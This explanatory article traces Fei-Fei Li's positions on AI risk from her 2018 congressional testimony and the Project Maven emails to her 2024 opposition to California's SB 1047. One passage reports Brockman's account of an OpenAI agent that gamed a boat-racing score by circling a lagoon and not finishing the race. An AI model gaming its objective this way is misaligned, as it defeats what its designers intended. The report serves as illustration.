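# Fei-Fei Li on AI risk and regulation: 2018 compared with 2024 to 2026

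## What did Fei-Fei Li tell Congress about AI in June 2018?

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, created ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs. In 2012 a team of graduate students from the University of Toronto used deep learning, a technique that passes data through many layers of simple artificial neurons, to win a contest based on ImageNet. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) treats that win as the start of the present AI boom. Li directed Stanford's AI lab from 2013 to 2018 and worked at Google from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the host's introduction in *Will Artificial Intelligence Enhance or Hack Humanity*. At Google she was chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organizations.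 She also co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that brings high school students from underrepresented groups into university AI labs.

Fei-Fei Li's views on the dangers of AI drew wide attention in 2018, when she testified before Congress and her emails about a Google contract with the Pentagon leaked to the press. They drew wide attention again from 2024 on, as she opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risk and called for policy based on "science, not science fiction". Her testimony helps show whether she changed her mind in between, because members of Congress asked her panel directly about catastrophe.

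Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, rather than one kind of task such as playing poker. Extreme risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. The usual argument for extreme risk is that people could build an AGI more capable than themselves, give it a goal that does not quite match what they want, and then be unable to correct it. In 2018 researchers disagreed widely about how close such systems were. Ford asked his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and the two who answered on the record said 2029 and 2200.

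### The hearing

On June 26, 2018, the research and technology subcommittee and the energy subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a joint hearing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), called "Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility". The committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) states that members would examine the difference between narrow and general intelligence and the research under way toward AGI. Representative Barbara Comstock of Virginia, who chaired, opened by saying that AGI was decades away. She then quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI threatens the existence of civilization, and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines.

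Li testified alongside Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress and advises it, and Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, was ill and sent written testimony.

Li spoke for AI4ALL, not for Google, where she was a chief scientist. In *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, the opening chapter of her 2023 memoir, she recalled that the panel had cited her efforts to diversify the field as a key reason for its interest in her. She also recalled worrying that people would take her for an industry insider because of her Google post, at a time when public anger at Silicon Valley was running high. Comstock read out the post when introducing her, and no member asked her about Google or its Pentagon contract.

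### Three pillars of human-centered AI

Li later said she wanted to deliver one idea, that it matters what motivates the people who develop AI and that the motive has to be human benefit. She called this approach human-centered AI. *House Science Committee Testimony*, her written statement to the subcommittees, divided it into three "pillars".

The first is that AI should draw more on the study of human intelligence. Li wrote that much of the recent success came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled, and that the resulting programs understood little of what they saw. A captioning program in her lab had described a photograph as a man riding a horse, but both were statues. Such programs also generalized badly from a few examples and missed context and emotion. She proposed working more closely with neuroscience, cognitive science and the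 behavioral sciences, reasoning that a machine with a better grasp of context would serve people's needs better. This is a call for more capable machines, and someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might not count it as a safety measure.

The second pillar was that AI should enhance people instead of replacing them. Li cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could in theory automate half of all current work activities, which she called alarming. As an example of AI that helps workers instead, she described sensors that her Stanford colleagues were developing with a children's hospital to track whether staff clean their hands. Hospital infections kill more than 90,000 people a year, often because of simple human error. In response to questions, she also discussed nurses' work, having spent much of the previous weeks in an intensive care unit with her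 mother. She said a nurse performs hundreds of different tasks in a shift, and software could take over some of them, such as typing up patient charts, without taking over the whole job.

A reader of Li's newspaper essay on the same theme had already raised the obvious objection in March. In *Fei-Fei Li*, a post on a City University of New York blog, Tony (2018) quoted Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, as saying that employers will replace workers wherever technology allows, and that stopping them would mean changing the basic incentives of a market economy. In her testimony, Li conceded that some disruption was inevitable and recommended retraining, but neither point really answers the objection.

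The third pillar was concern for AI's effect on people, and most of the dangers she named fall under it. She noted that widely used face-recognition software identified white men considerably more accurately than women or people with darker skin. Programs that could not explain their reasoning were beginning to inform parole hearings and loan decisions, and systems that learn from personal records would strain privacy and security. Researchers had already documented these harms or could see them coming in products then on sale, and none was an extreme risk in the sense defined above. Li also wrote of AI that "we know little about the impact it will have on the world", and that society would soon face changes nobody could imagine. She took this as a reason for humility, but did not say what the worst of those changes might be.

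### What she asked for

Li mostly asked the government for attention and money. She said policymakers should discuss AI as actively as they discuss nuclear technology, biotechnology and energy security, and that all three branches needed people who understood it. She wanted Congress to fund science and engineering education, with outreach to underrepresented groups, starting as early as possible. She also asked it to fund research, saying in a line people have quoted since that AI is "too important to be owned by private interests alone".

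That statement introduces Li's case for publicly funded research, which she said could give the technology a transparent and ethical foundation. It isn't a demand to rein in the companies, though it sounds like one out of context. It was still a pointed remark for a Google executive to make in the summer of 2018, but acting on it would have required very little of Google.

She wanted universities to stop separating computer science from the humanities and social sciences, through shared classes, seminars and projects. She said companies should better balance the interests of shareholders with those of everyone else, and match their investment with "ethical, responsible policies". She praised the firms that had published ethical guidelines but said this was only a start.

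Very little of this was binding regulation, though two passages came close. Li wrote that licensing and certification would have to expand to cover machines that do medical, legal and other regulated work without a human involved, and that the law would have to evolve to settle who is accountable when AI plays a larger part in people's lives. She named no agency, rule or deadline for either. Representative Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon pressed her on the second point, asking how such laws would come about and who would decide what counts as ethical. According to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Li answered by discussing ethical guidelines, the principles that companies were starting to issue, and university seminars. She hoped that government would join in and invest.

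Li's reticence about regulation was ordinary for 2018, and it is weak evidence of how she would have responded to a bill that proposed legal limits on the development of AI. Nobody on the panel proposed such limits. Brockman, who took extreme risk far more seriously than Li did, told the same hearing that no new agency was necessary and that government should begin by measuring progress in the field. Persons went furthest, calling for new regulatory approaches. His main example was the "sandbox", a way to test new products and business models and let regulators learn from the tests.

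Three months earlier, she had asked even less of government. Li (2018), in *How to Make A.I. That's Good for People*, an op-ed that the New York Times ran on March 7, presented the same three goals and the same image of a horse and rider. She worried that enthusiasm for AI was keeping people from reckoning with its effects on society, and she listed a pitfall that she left out of the testimony, the geopolitical consequences of a global race in AI. But she asked governments only to do more to encourage computer science education, especially among girls and minorities. The op-ed does not discuss licensing, accountability law, public research or private ownership. The difference is more likely due to her having about eight hundred words in March and an audience of legislators in June than to a change over the spring in how large a role she saw for the state.

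### Doomsday, AGI and "even legislation"

Representative Marc Veasey of Texas asked the most direct question about extreme risk. He mentioned the "doomsday-like" comparisons people were making, and asked anyone on the panel to what extent the worst case was a legitimate concern and what could be done about it.

Brockman answered first. He said that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, except that events might unfold much faster. He saw real risks that malicious people might use the technology, that its builders might fail to make it safe, or that its owners might give it values that few others share. Persons agreed that there were risks but wanted members to be clear-eyed about them and not assume the technology could do far more than it could. Veasey then asked Brockman a follow-up about malicious uses and yielded his time. Li did not respond,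 but little can be inferred from that alone, since the question was open to all and the exchange moved on quickly.

Li returned to the term "doomsday scenario" unprompted when Representative Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut asked about diversity and ethics, recalling that somebody had just used it. If people woke up in twenty years and found that the field's leaders and practitioners still lacked diversity, she said, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She gave three reasons. AI would create jobs that all kinds of people should share in. The field needed a broad pool of talent to be inventive. Finally, a narrow group of developers was more likely to produce face recognition that works best on white men, or software that makes unfair decisions about loans.

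Li took a word that Veasey had used for catastrophe and applied it to a different problem, which she had worked on for years and which had brought her to the hearing. The remark shows her priorities, but she did not argue in it that the catastrophic scenario was impossible or even unlikely.

Li's written answers to members' follow-up questions (pages 105 to 109 of the printed record) are more explicit. Comstock asked what research would best advance AGI and who should do it. Li had not used the term in her written testimony or at the hearing, and she now cautioned against making AGI the focus. She wrote that researchers did not agree that a distinction between AI and AGI was necessary or even made sense and, more importantly, that existing AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and health care. In the same answer, she said governments could use "funding, public research projects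 and even legislation" to keep the work transparent and committed to the common good. That is the closest she came in 2018 to endorsing new law on AI development, and the word "even" suggests that she saw legislation as the most extreme of the three options.

Representative Neal Dunn of Florida sent questions about how confidently anyone could rule out psychopathic AI. He cited Norman, an image-labeling program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had deliberately trained on frightening pictures. He also asked about machine empathy, perfect consciousness and algorithms that override their data. Li replied that the field was too young to speak of confidence on "such speculative topics" and that any speculation called for caution. She treated Norman as a lesson about training data, saying people did know that present machines could reflect and amplify human faults,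 so developers had a duty to learn from those mistakes and contain them before they grew.

Brockman received the same questions, and his replies are also in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record. He agreed with Li about the data but described a second kind of failure, from an experiment in which OpenAI had trained a program to get the highest score in a boat-racing game. Its designers assumed it would learn to finish the race quickly, but it found a lagoon where it could turn in circles, knocking over the same targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and hit other boats. The designers had failed to write down what they wanted, and neither biased data nor ill will was involved. Worries about extreme risk rest largely on what would happen if designers made that mistake with a much more powerful system. Li's principle that machine values are human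 values, which she borrowed from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, doesn't cover this kind of failure, because people with good values can still specify a goal badly.

They also differed about timing. Brockman argued that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that data was becoming less of a constraint because newer systems could learn from unlabeled text or simulations. He said computing power was growing at an unprecedented rate. OpenAI had found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's law, the historical trend of a doubling every eighteen months, the increase would have been twelvefold. He expected the growth to continue for at least five more years on proven hardware. He argued that preparation for AGI should begin because nobody could confidently rule out that this growth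 would produce it, though he did not claim that it would.

Persons replied that many experts were mildly skeptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. Li gave no date for AGI. She repeatedly called AI "nascent" and suggested to Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a former physicist, that the field might still be in its pre-Newtonian days. That is closer to Persons's view than to Brockman's. But she did not address the figures on computing power, the strongest evidence presented that day for taking AGI seriously.

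Representative Daniel Lipinski of Illinois and Persons, not Li, contrasted science with science fiction. In his opening statement, Lipinski moved from Hollywood's intelligent robots to the need for "informed science-based policymaking". Persons warned against a "science-fiction-type narrative" in his reply to Veasey. Neither man used the contrast to dismiss the long-term questions altogether. Lipinski said in the same statement that Congress would probably have to deal with the problems science fiction raises about humans and intelligent robots, and needed to be ready. Brockman told Lipinski that too much of the argument about AGI relied on emotion and intuition, and that "science-based reasoning" about the trend in computing was the reason to start preparing.

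## What did the leaked Project Maven emails show, and what did Li do next?

While Li was publicly making the case for human-centered AI, the Google division where she was chief AI scientist was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone video. About four weeks before she testified to Congress, reporters published parts of some of her emails about the contract. In the emails, from September 2017, she welcomed the deal and urged colleagues not to mention AI in any announcement. Readers can compare this private advice, given with a large potential sale at stake, with the principles she presented to Congress.

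### What Google supplied

The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. In July of that year the program's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, told a defense conference that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". According to C4ISRNET (2018), Cukor said AI would complement the human operator, letting analysts review two or three times as much material in the same time. This required training software to recognize weapons and other objects in the footage. Image recognition was Li's specialty, and BusinessLIVE's *Fei-Fei Li, Google’s AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) notes that many of Google Cloud's AI products built on it.

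Google said that it was providing open-source tools for TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, and that the work was for "non-offensive uses only". The digital rights group EFF noted that a protest letter from Google employees implied the company was providing much more, including expert advice and engineers. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal timeline that supports the employees' account. According to the timeline, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would test the product, and Google engineers refined it with the military. The first task was to detect, classify and, to a limited extent, track certain objects, and the team was considering harder tasks. Google also reportedly pitched a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool. According to Quartz's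 summary, the tool would let users click on any building in a city to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles and crowds.

People can reasonably disagree about whether this was weapons work. Software that points out a truck to an analyst does not order a strike, but the analyst's findings may lead to one. A writer whose book covers Maven told The Wire China that the founding memo narrowly defined the project as AI for drone video, and that for several years even internal discussions did not use the word "targeting", but that the project was always about much more than video.

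The value of the contract was also disputed. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told employees that it was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over eighteen months. Black added that as the program grew, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, though it could also refer to the Pentagon's total spending on Maven. The sales team saw Maven as a way to win larger contracts. Black called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning a contract worth $10 billion over ten years that Google hoped to win. Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) first attributed the $250 million figure to Li and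 was later corrected. Li does not discuss the sums in the published parts of her own emails.

Google worked with the Pentagon through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Black wrote that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval.

### Li's advice to the sales team

By late September 2017 Google was close to winning the contract and had no plan for the press. Its defense sales and communications staff began discussing by email whether and how to make the work public. Li wrote to Scott Frohman, the head of defense and intelligence sales, on September 24.

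Li's message, which SiliconANGLE (2018) quotes from a report by the technology site Gizmodo, begins by saying it was "so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN" and that landing it would be "a great win". She thought Google should do "a good PR" on its collaboration with the Defense Department, but from a "vanilla cloud technology angle", meaning storage, networks, security and the like. She wrote that colleagues should "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI".

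Her reasons were all about how the news would look. She said Google was already struggling with privacy questions over AI and data, and that weaponized AI, perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field, would be "red meat to the media". She reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war, and said she did not know what would happen if reporters took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Google Cloud had spent 2017 presenting itself as "Democratizing AI", and she had discussed a second theme, "Humanistic AI for enterprise", with Greene. She urged her colleagues to be "super careful" with these "very positive images".

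Black saw the publicity differently, writing that the contract would "eventually get out", perhaps through a public records request. Black asked whether it would be best to release the news on Google's own terms, and suggested that the buzz might help. The published excerpts don't make clear whether Black was replying to Li or had written first. Google did not announce the contract, and the public learned of it from the press in March 2018.

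Li did want Google to tell people that it was working with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon was buying AI, so an announcement about storage and networks would have been misleading. The Intercept (2019) reported a later email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI". By then it was roughly accurate to describe Google's role as generic cloud services, but it had not been in 2017.

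Li's mention of Musk is the only reference in the excerpts to anything like a catastrophe. She treated his remark as something that would make bad coverage worse, which was relevant to what her colleagues were discussing. Her mention of it doesn't show whether she thought he was right.

Reporters published only parts of the exchange. The excerpts show that Li was glad of the contract, but not whether she helped to win it. Business Insider's *Google's rock star chief scientist for AI is under fire* (2018) could not determine this either, though it ruled her out as the final decision-maker. Greene oversaw the Pentagon contracts and defended them at staff meetings. The excerpts contain no ethical doubts from Li and no sign that she knew about the proposed city surveillance tool, but she may have raised doubts in another message or in a meeting.

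### The leak, Google's pledge and Li's departure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 24, 2017 | Li sends her advice to the defense sales team |
| March 6, 2018 | Gizmodo reports the contract and Google confirms the work |
| May 30–31, 2018 | The New York Times and The Intercept publish parts of the emails |
| June 1, 2018 | Greene tells staff that Google will not renew the contract |
| June 7, 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
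| June 26, 2018 | Li testifies to the House subcommittees |
| September 2018 | Google announces Li's successor |
| March 2019 | Google's Maven contract ends |
| Spring 2019 | Stanford launches its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) |

Li's op-ed on making AI good for people ran in the New York Times on March 7, a day after Gizmodo's story. The essay came too soon after the story to be a considered response to it, but by then Li had known about the contract for more than five months.

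About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to end the contract, and around a dozen resigned. When the emails leaked in May, some coverage was favorable to Li. Business Insider, summarizing the New York Times report, presented her as a scientist who had warned of the controversy and called her remarks prophetic. That view became harder to defend after Gizmodo's June 1 story, which included the line about "a great win". Li had correctly predicted the outcry, but she was warning against the publicity, not the work.

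Li had replied to the New York Times before the Gizmodo story. She said she believed in human-centered AI that benefits people "in positive and benevolent ways", and that taking part in "any project that I think is to weaponize AI" was "deeply against my principles". The wording leaves open whether she thought Maven was such a project.

Current and former employees told Business Insider that the emails had hurt her standing inside the company. Some of them thought she looked complicit in the deal, and her critics said a military contract should have alarmed someone known for advocating ethical AI. She went to Washington amid this criticism. She did not want to be seen as an industry insider, but the leak had given people a specific reason to see her as one.

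Google's new principles were less than three weeks old when Li testified. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the company would refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The pledge did not rule out all military work, and Walker's 2019 email listed cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care as areas where Google was still exploring it.

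In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Fortune (2026) reported that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite an open letter signed by close to 600 employees. Li had left the company years earlier and had no evident part in either decision, but both bear on her testimony because she had answered Representative Bonamici's question about law partly by pointing to company principles. Google's best-known promise of that kind lasted less than seven years, and the company could drop it without anyone's permission, which it could not do with a statute.

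In September 2018 Google announced that Andrew Moore, who had worked there from 2006 to 2014, would replace Li. The evidence suggests that the Maven scandal did not push her out. She had come to Google on leave from Stanford, and Business Insider had reported in June that the leave was due to end in the second half of the year. Google said it had planned the change in advance, and Silicon Republic found no indication that the Maven controversy had prompted it. She also stayed on as an adviser, which would be odd if she and Google had fallen out. The controversy may have made it easier for her to leave, or made Google less keen to keep her, but that is speculation.

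### Principle or corporate image?

The emails can be read as evidence that human-centered AI was, at least in part, a brand meant to attract business customers. Li called "Democratizing AI" a theme that Google Cloud had been building. In the same sentence, she mentioned "Humanistic AI" for "enterprise", meaning business customers, and she described both themes as images to protect. Those images had commercial value because Google was third in cloud computing, behind Amazon and Microsoft, and BusinessLIVE reported that it relied heavily on its AI tools to attract clients.

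The other possibility is that Li believed in the principle and wrote about the announcement because that was what the salespeople and publicists were discussing. She could have held the view sincerely and also known that it was good for business. There is good evidence that she cared about the social side of AI before she joined Google, though it has little to do with the military. In the New America interview *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, she described starting a summer program at Stanford in 2015 with her former student Olga Russakovsky to bring high school girls into AI research. She linked the program, which became AI4ALL in early 2017, to a belief that the people who create AI shape its values.

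The second account is the more plausible description of her motives, but it does not dispose of the problem.

Maven, as Cukor described it, fits one of Li's three pillars almost perfectly, because the software would enhance a human analyst and replace nobody. That pillar doesn't cover what the analyst is doing, so it gave her no reason to refuse the work. Her third pillar, concern for AI's effect on people, could have led her to ask what happens to the people in the video. In the published excerpts, the only harm she discusses is harm to Google. If she thought Maven was harmless analysis, her enthusiasm was consistent with her principles, but then those principles ruled out less than her audiences probably assumed.

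Her advice on publicity is harder to defend on either account. In September 2017 she recommended describing an AI contract to the public without mentioning AI. Nine months later she told Congress that governments could help keep AI work transparent.

### The founding of HAI

Li returned to Stanford and co-founded HAI with John Etchemendy, a former provost of the university. She told an interviewer at New America that the institute officially launched in spring 2019, but that she and many colleagues had begun the groundwork at Stanford in early 2017. By her account, work on the institute was under way well before the Maven contract ended, although its opening in the same season can make it look like an act of repair.

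That would put the start of the work months before the emails and more than a year before the leak. This is her own later account, but she gave it while correcting a date that was too early, not while defending herself over Maven. The emails offer some support, since she was already using the term "Humanistic AI" in September 2017. The controversy is unlikely to have been the origin of the project, though it could have affected how quickly she and her colleagues moved or how much of her time she gave to it.

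In an interview with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, Li said HAI's purpose was to advance AI research, education, policy and outreach to improve the human condition. HAI's founding principles are the three pillars of her testimony in reverse order, with concern for AI's effects on people first and the call to draw on the study of human intelligence last. The new order may reflect a change in her priorities, or only the institute's need to recruit economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. HAI also brought disciplines together, as she had asked universities to do in her testimony.

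## Why did Li oppose SB 1047, and what regulation did she support afterwards?

In 2018 Li did not have to take a position on a particular AI bill. In August 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. In an op-ed published by Fortune on August 6, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Li, 2024), she called the bill well-meaning but warned of unintended consequences for the whole country. She made five main objections, some of which depend on the bill's exact wording on that date.

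### The bill as it stood on August 6

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the July 3 version was current when Li's op-ed appeared, and the next amendments came on August 19. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June, describes nearly the same bill. In Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, opponents complain that the July revision did little beyond settling the cost threshold.

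The bill applied to "covered models", which the definition quoted by the law firm Orrick (2024) limited to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. From 2027 a new state agency could change the computing thresholds, but not the $100 million figure. The committee's staff wrote that no model this advanced was yet known to exist.

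Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what counted:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
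- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an outside auditor.

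California's attorney general would enforce the bill's requirements. A first violation carried a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and later violations up to 30%. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), when Li objected, the attorney general could still sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Legislators removed that power later in August, at the request of the AI company Anthropic. Li was therefore objecting to a stricter bill than the one that reached the governor.

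### Liability for other people's misuse

Li wrote that if somebody misused a model, the bill would also hold its original developer liable. She wrote that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use.

She was partly right about the original developer's liability. The bill covered enabling a critical harm as well as causing one, and the developer's duties extended to copies that other people had modified, up to the fine-tuning threshold. A developer could have faced a lawsuit over an attack that a stranger carried out with its model, but only if it had failed in its own duties by skipping safeguards or releasing a model whose risk was unreasonable.

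The rest of the objection misreads the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, replied to Li in an open letter that developers needed only reasonable safeguards against a short list of disasters, not predictions of every use. He added that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at the White House and in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the same point about voluntary promises in his reply in Fortune, and called the bill a bare minimum that left developers to assess their own risks. Wiener had earlier answered a cruder version of the complaint, that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. "Incorrect predictions about a model’s performance are not perjury," he wrote to two of the bill's opponents in the technology industry.

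Budding coders do not spend $100 million on a training run. Brookings cited Li's phrase about them as an example of what may have been the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill, the claim that it directly regulated small developers.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it. Li argued that the shutdown requirement, which she and other critics called a "kill switch", would devastate the people who build on such models. She said they would hesitate to write code if they feared the programs they had downloaded would be deleted.

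The bill's wording gave some basis for Li's claim. It defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, so the drafters evidently meant to exempt downloaded copies. The committee's staff told the open source community that it could "rest easy", and Marcus read the bill the same way. But the words "a covered model" were not limited to models under the developer's control, so a literal reader could take them to include a model that had been published. Brookings called the question ambiguous and did not list Li's claim as a clear misrepresentation. Legislators then settled it by changing the phrase to "a covered model controlled by a developer" in the final text, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces.

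So Li's reading was possible but unlikely, and it was out of date within weeks. Her fear of deletion had less support, since nothing in the bill required developers to include a way to erase copies on other people's machines.

Li's conclusion about open-weight models was more defensible than the reason she gave for it, and she could have made a better argument from the bill's rules on modified copies. Brookings noted that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open-weight models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company with a dangerous model might have been unable to give reasonable assurance about what others would do with it, and so might not have published it. Context Fund made roughly this argument, predicting that large open-weight models would become hard to develop in California. Brookings accepted that the bill would make releases harder where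 a jury would find them careless, but added that existing negligence law might do so anyway. Whether making releases harder is a defect depends on how dangerous the models are. People who think the models could help someone build a biological weapon would say that the bill was meant to do this.

### Academic research

Li predicted that SB 1047 would be a "death knell" for academic AI, but she conceded in the same op-ed that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. Her case therefore depended on two indirect effects. First, students and researchers study open-weight models and would suffer if companies stopped releasing them. This worry is reasonable, but only as strong as the argument about open-weight models. Second, universities would come under the bill if government funding ever let them train models on the same scale as companies. That is true, but a university with $100 million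 for a single training run could presumably afford to test the result, and its model would be no safer than a company's.

In her op-ed, Li called for more public investment in AI but didn't mention that SB 1047 included some. The bill would have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In the final text, this depended on the legislature funding it, so Li may have thought it worth little. Still, she had asked Congress for public support for AI research in 2018, and omitting CalCompute made the bill look more hostile to universities than it was.

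### An arbitrary threshold, and silence on bias and deepfakes

Li called the threshold arbitrary and described it as covering models that met either its computing test or its cost test. But the bill covered newly trained models only if they met both. Brookings explains that legislators added the cost test because, as computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on computing power alone would eventually catch small companies.

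Her broader complaint is a matter of judgment. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do, and a worse guide to how much harm it will cause, which also depends on who uses it and for what. But a developer can calculate the amount of computing before training begins, when there is no model to test. Any numerical cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and Li did not propose a better one.

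Li was right that SB 1047 did not address bias or deepfakes. She called this gap the "most alarming" feature of the bill and said the bill failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". But California could deal with deepfakes in other laws, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed several that September, on AI in elections and entertainment. Wiener had written SB 1047 to address weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and Li's op-ed does not mention any of them. In 2018 she had similarly answered talk of doomsday by discussing diversity in the field.

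Li wrote "I am not anti-AI governance", called legislation critical to the safe advance of AI, and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill. This was already a warmer endorsement of legislation than her passing mention of it to Congress in 2018. But Marcus criticized her for making no concrete suggestion for preventing mass casualties or large cyberattacks, and said that without a serious alternative he favored SB 1047.

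### World Labs, Andreessen Horowitz and AMD

Li's op-ed in Fortune did not mention World Labs, the company she had co-founded earlier that year to build AI models of three-dimensional space. Fortune's description of her under the headline also left it out, calling her only a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs and was one of the bill's most vocal opponents. Critics including the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that Li had not disclosed the connection.

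The Financial Times had reported the investment in July, but few of Fortune's readers would have known about it. An author who attacks a bill that her investor is fighting should tell her readers about the investment. Li does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. Marcus, who disputed most of her points, wrote that he was sure she had argued in good faith.

It is harder to show that the money shaped her opinion. World Labs announced $230 million in funding in September 2024. A company of that size was unlikely to spend $100 million training a single model soon, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. Li had also been calling for public research money since at least 2018, long before the company existed. But she wrote that the bill would hurt "little tech", a phrase Andreessen Horowitz had used in the title of a political manifesto a month earlier, and she made a mistake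 about small developers that the firm was also spreading. This suggests she was listening to the bill's opponents in the industry, but it does not show that she would have supported it with different investors. Many academics with no stake in World Labs also opposed the bill.

Her commercial interests have since grown. On September 28, 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for a reported $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD was already a shareholder, having first invested in the startup's Series B, its second major funding round (AMD, *Investing in World Labs*). The sale closed on November 13, and AMD paid with nearly 15 million of its shares, according to a securities filing cited by Kwon (2026) in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports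 to its chief executive, Lisa Su (Evertiq, 2026, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*).

The 2026 sale is relevant to anything Li says about regulation from now on, though it cannot explain her 2024 op-ed. AMD sells chips that developers use to train AI, and World Labs announced that the two companies would build "widely accessible open models" together. Rules on large training runs or open-weight releases would therefore affect her employer directly.

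### The veto and the working group

The op-ed was soon useful to the bill's opponents in Washington. In mid-August, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, publicly opposed it the next day and cited Li as one of the world's leading thinkers on AI.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley (2024) summarized his reason as concern about which models the bill covered. Like Li, he objected to the bill's threshold, but she thought it would restrict too much research, while he worried that it would miss smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security.

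On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop an alternative. She led a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

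The group did not endorse or oppose any bill. It wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire data, handle safety and security, and test models before release, and about the models' effects afterwards. It recommended evaluation by outsiders, so that companies are not the only judges of their own products, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. It suggested that whistleblower protections might also cover dangerous conduct that is not yet illegal. It also proposed a system for reporting incidents, similar to those in aviation and medicine, that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

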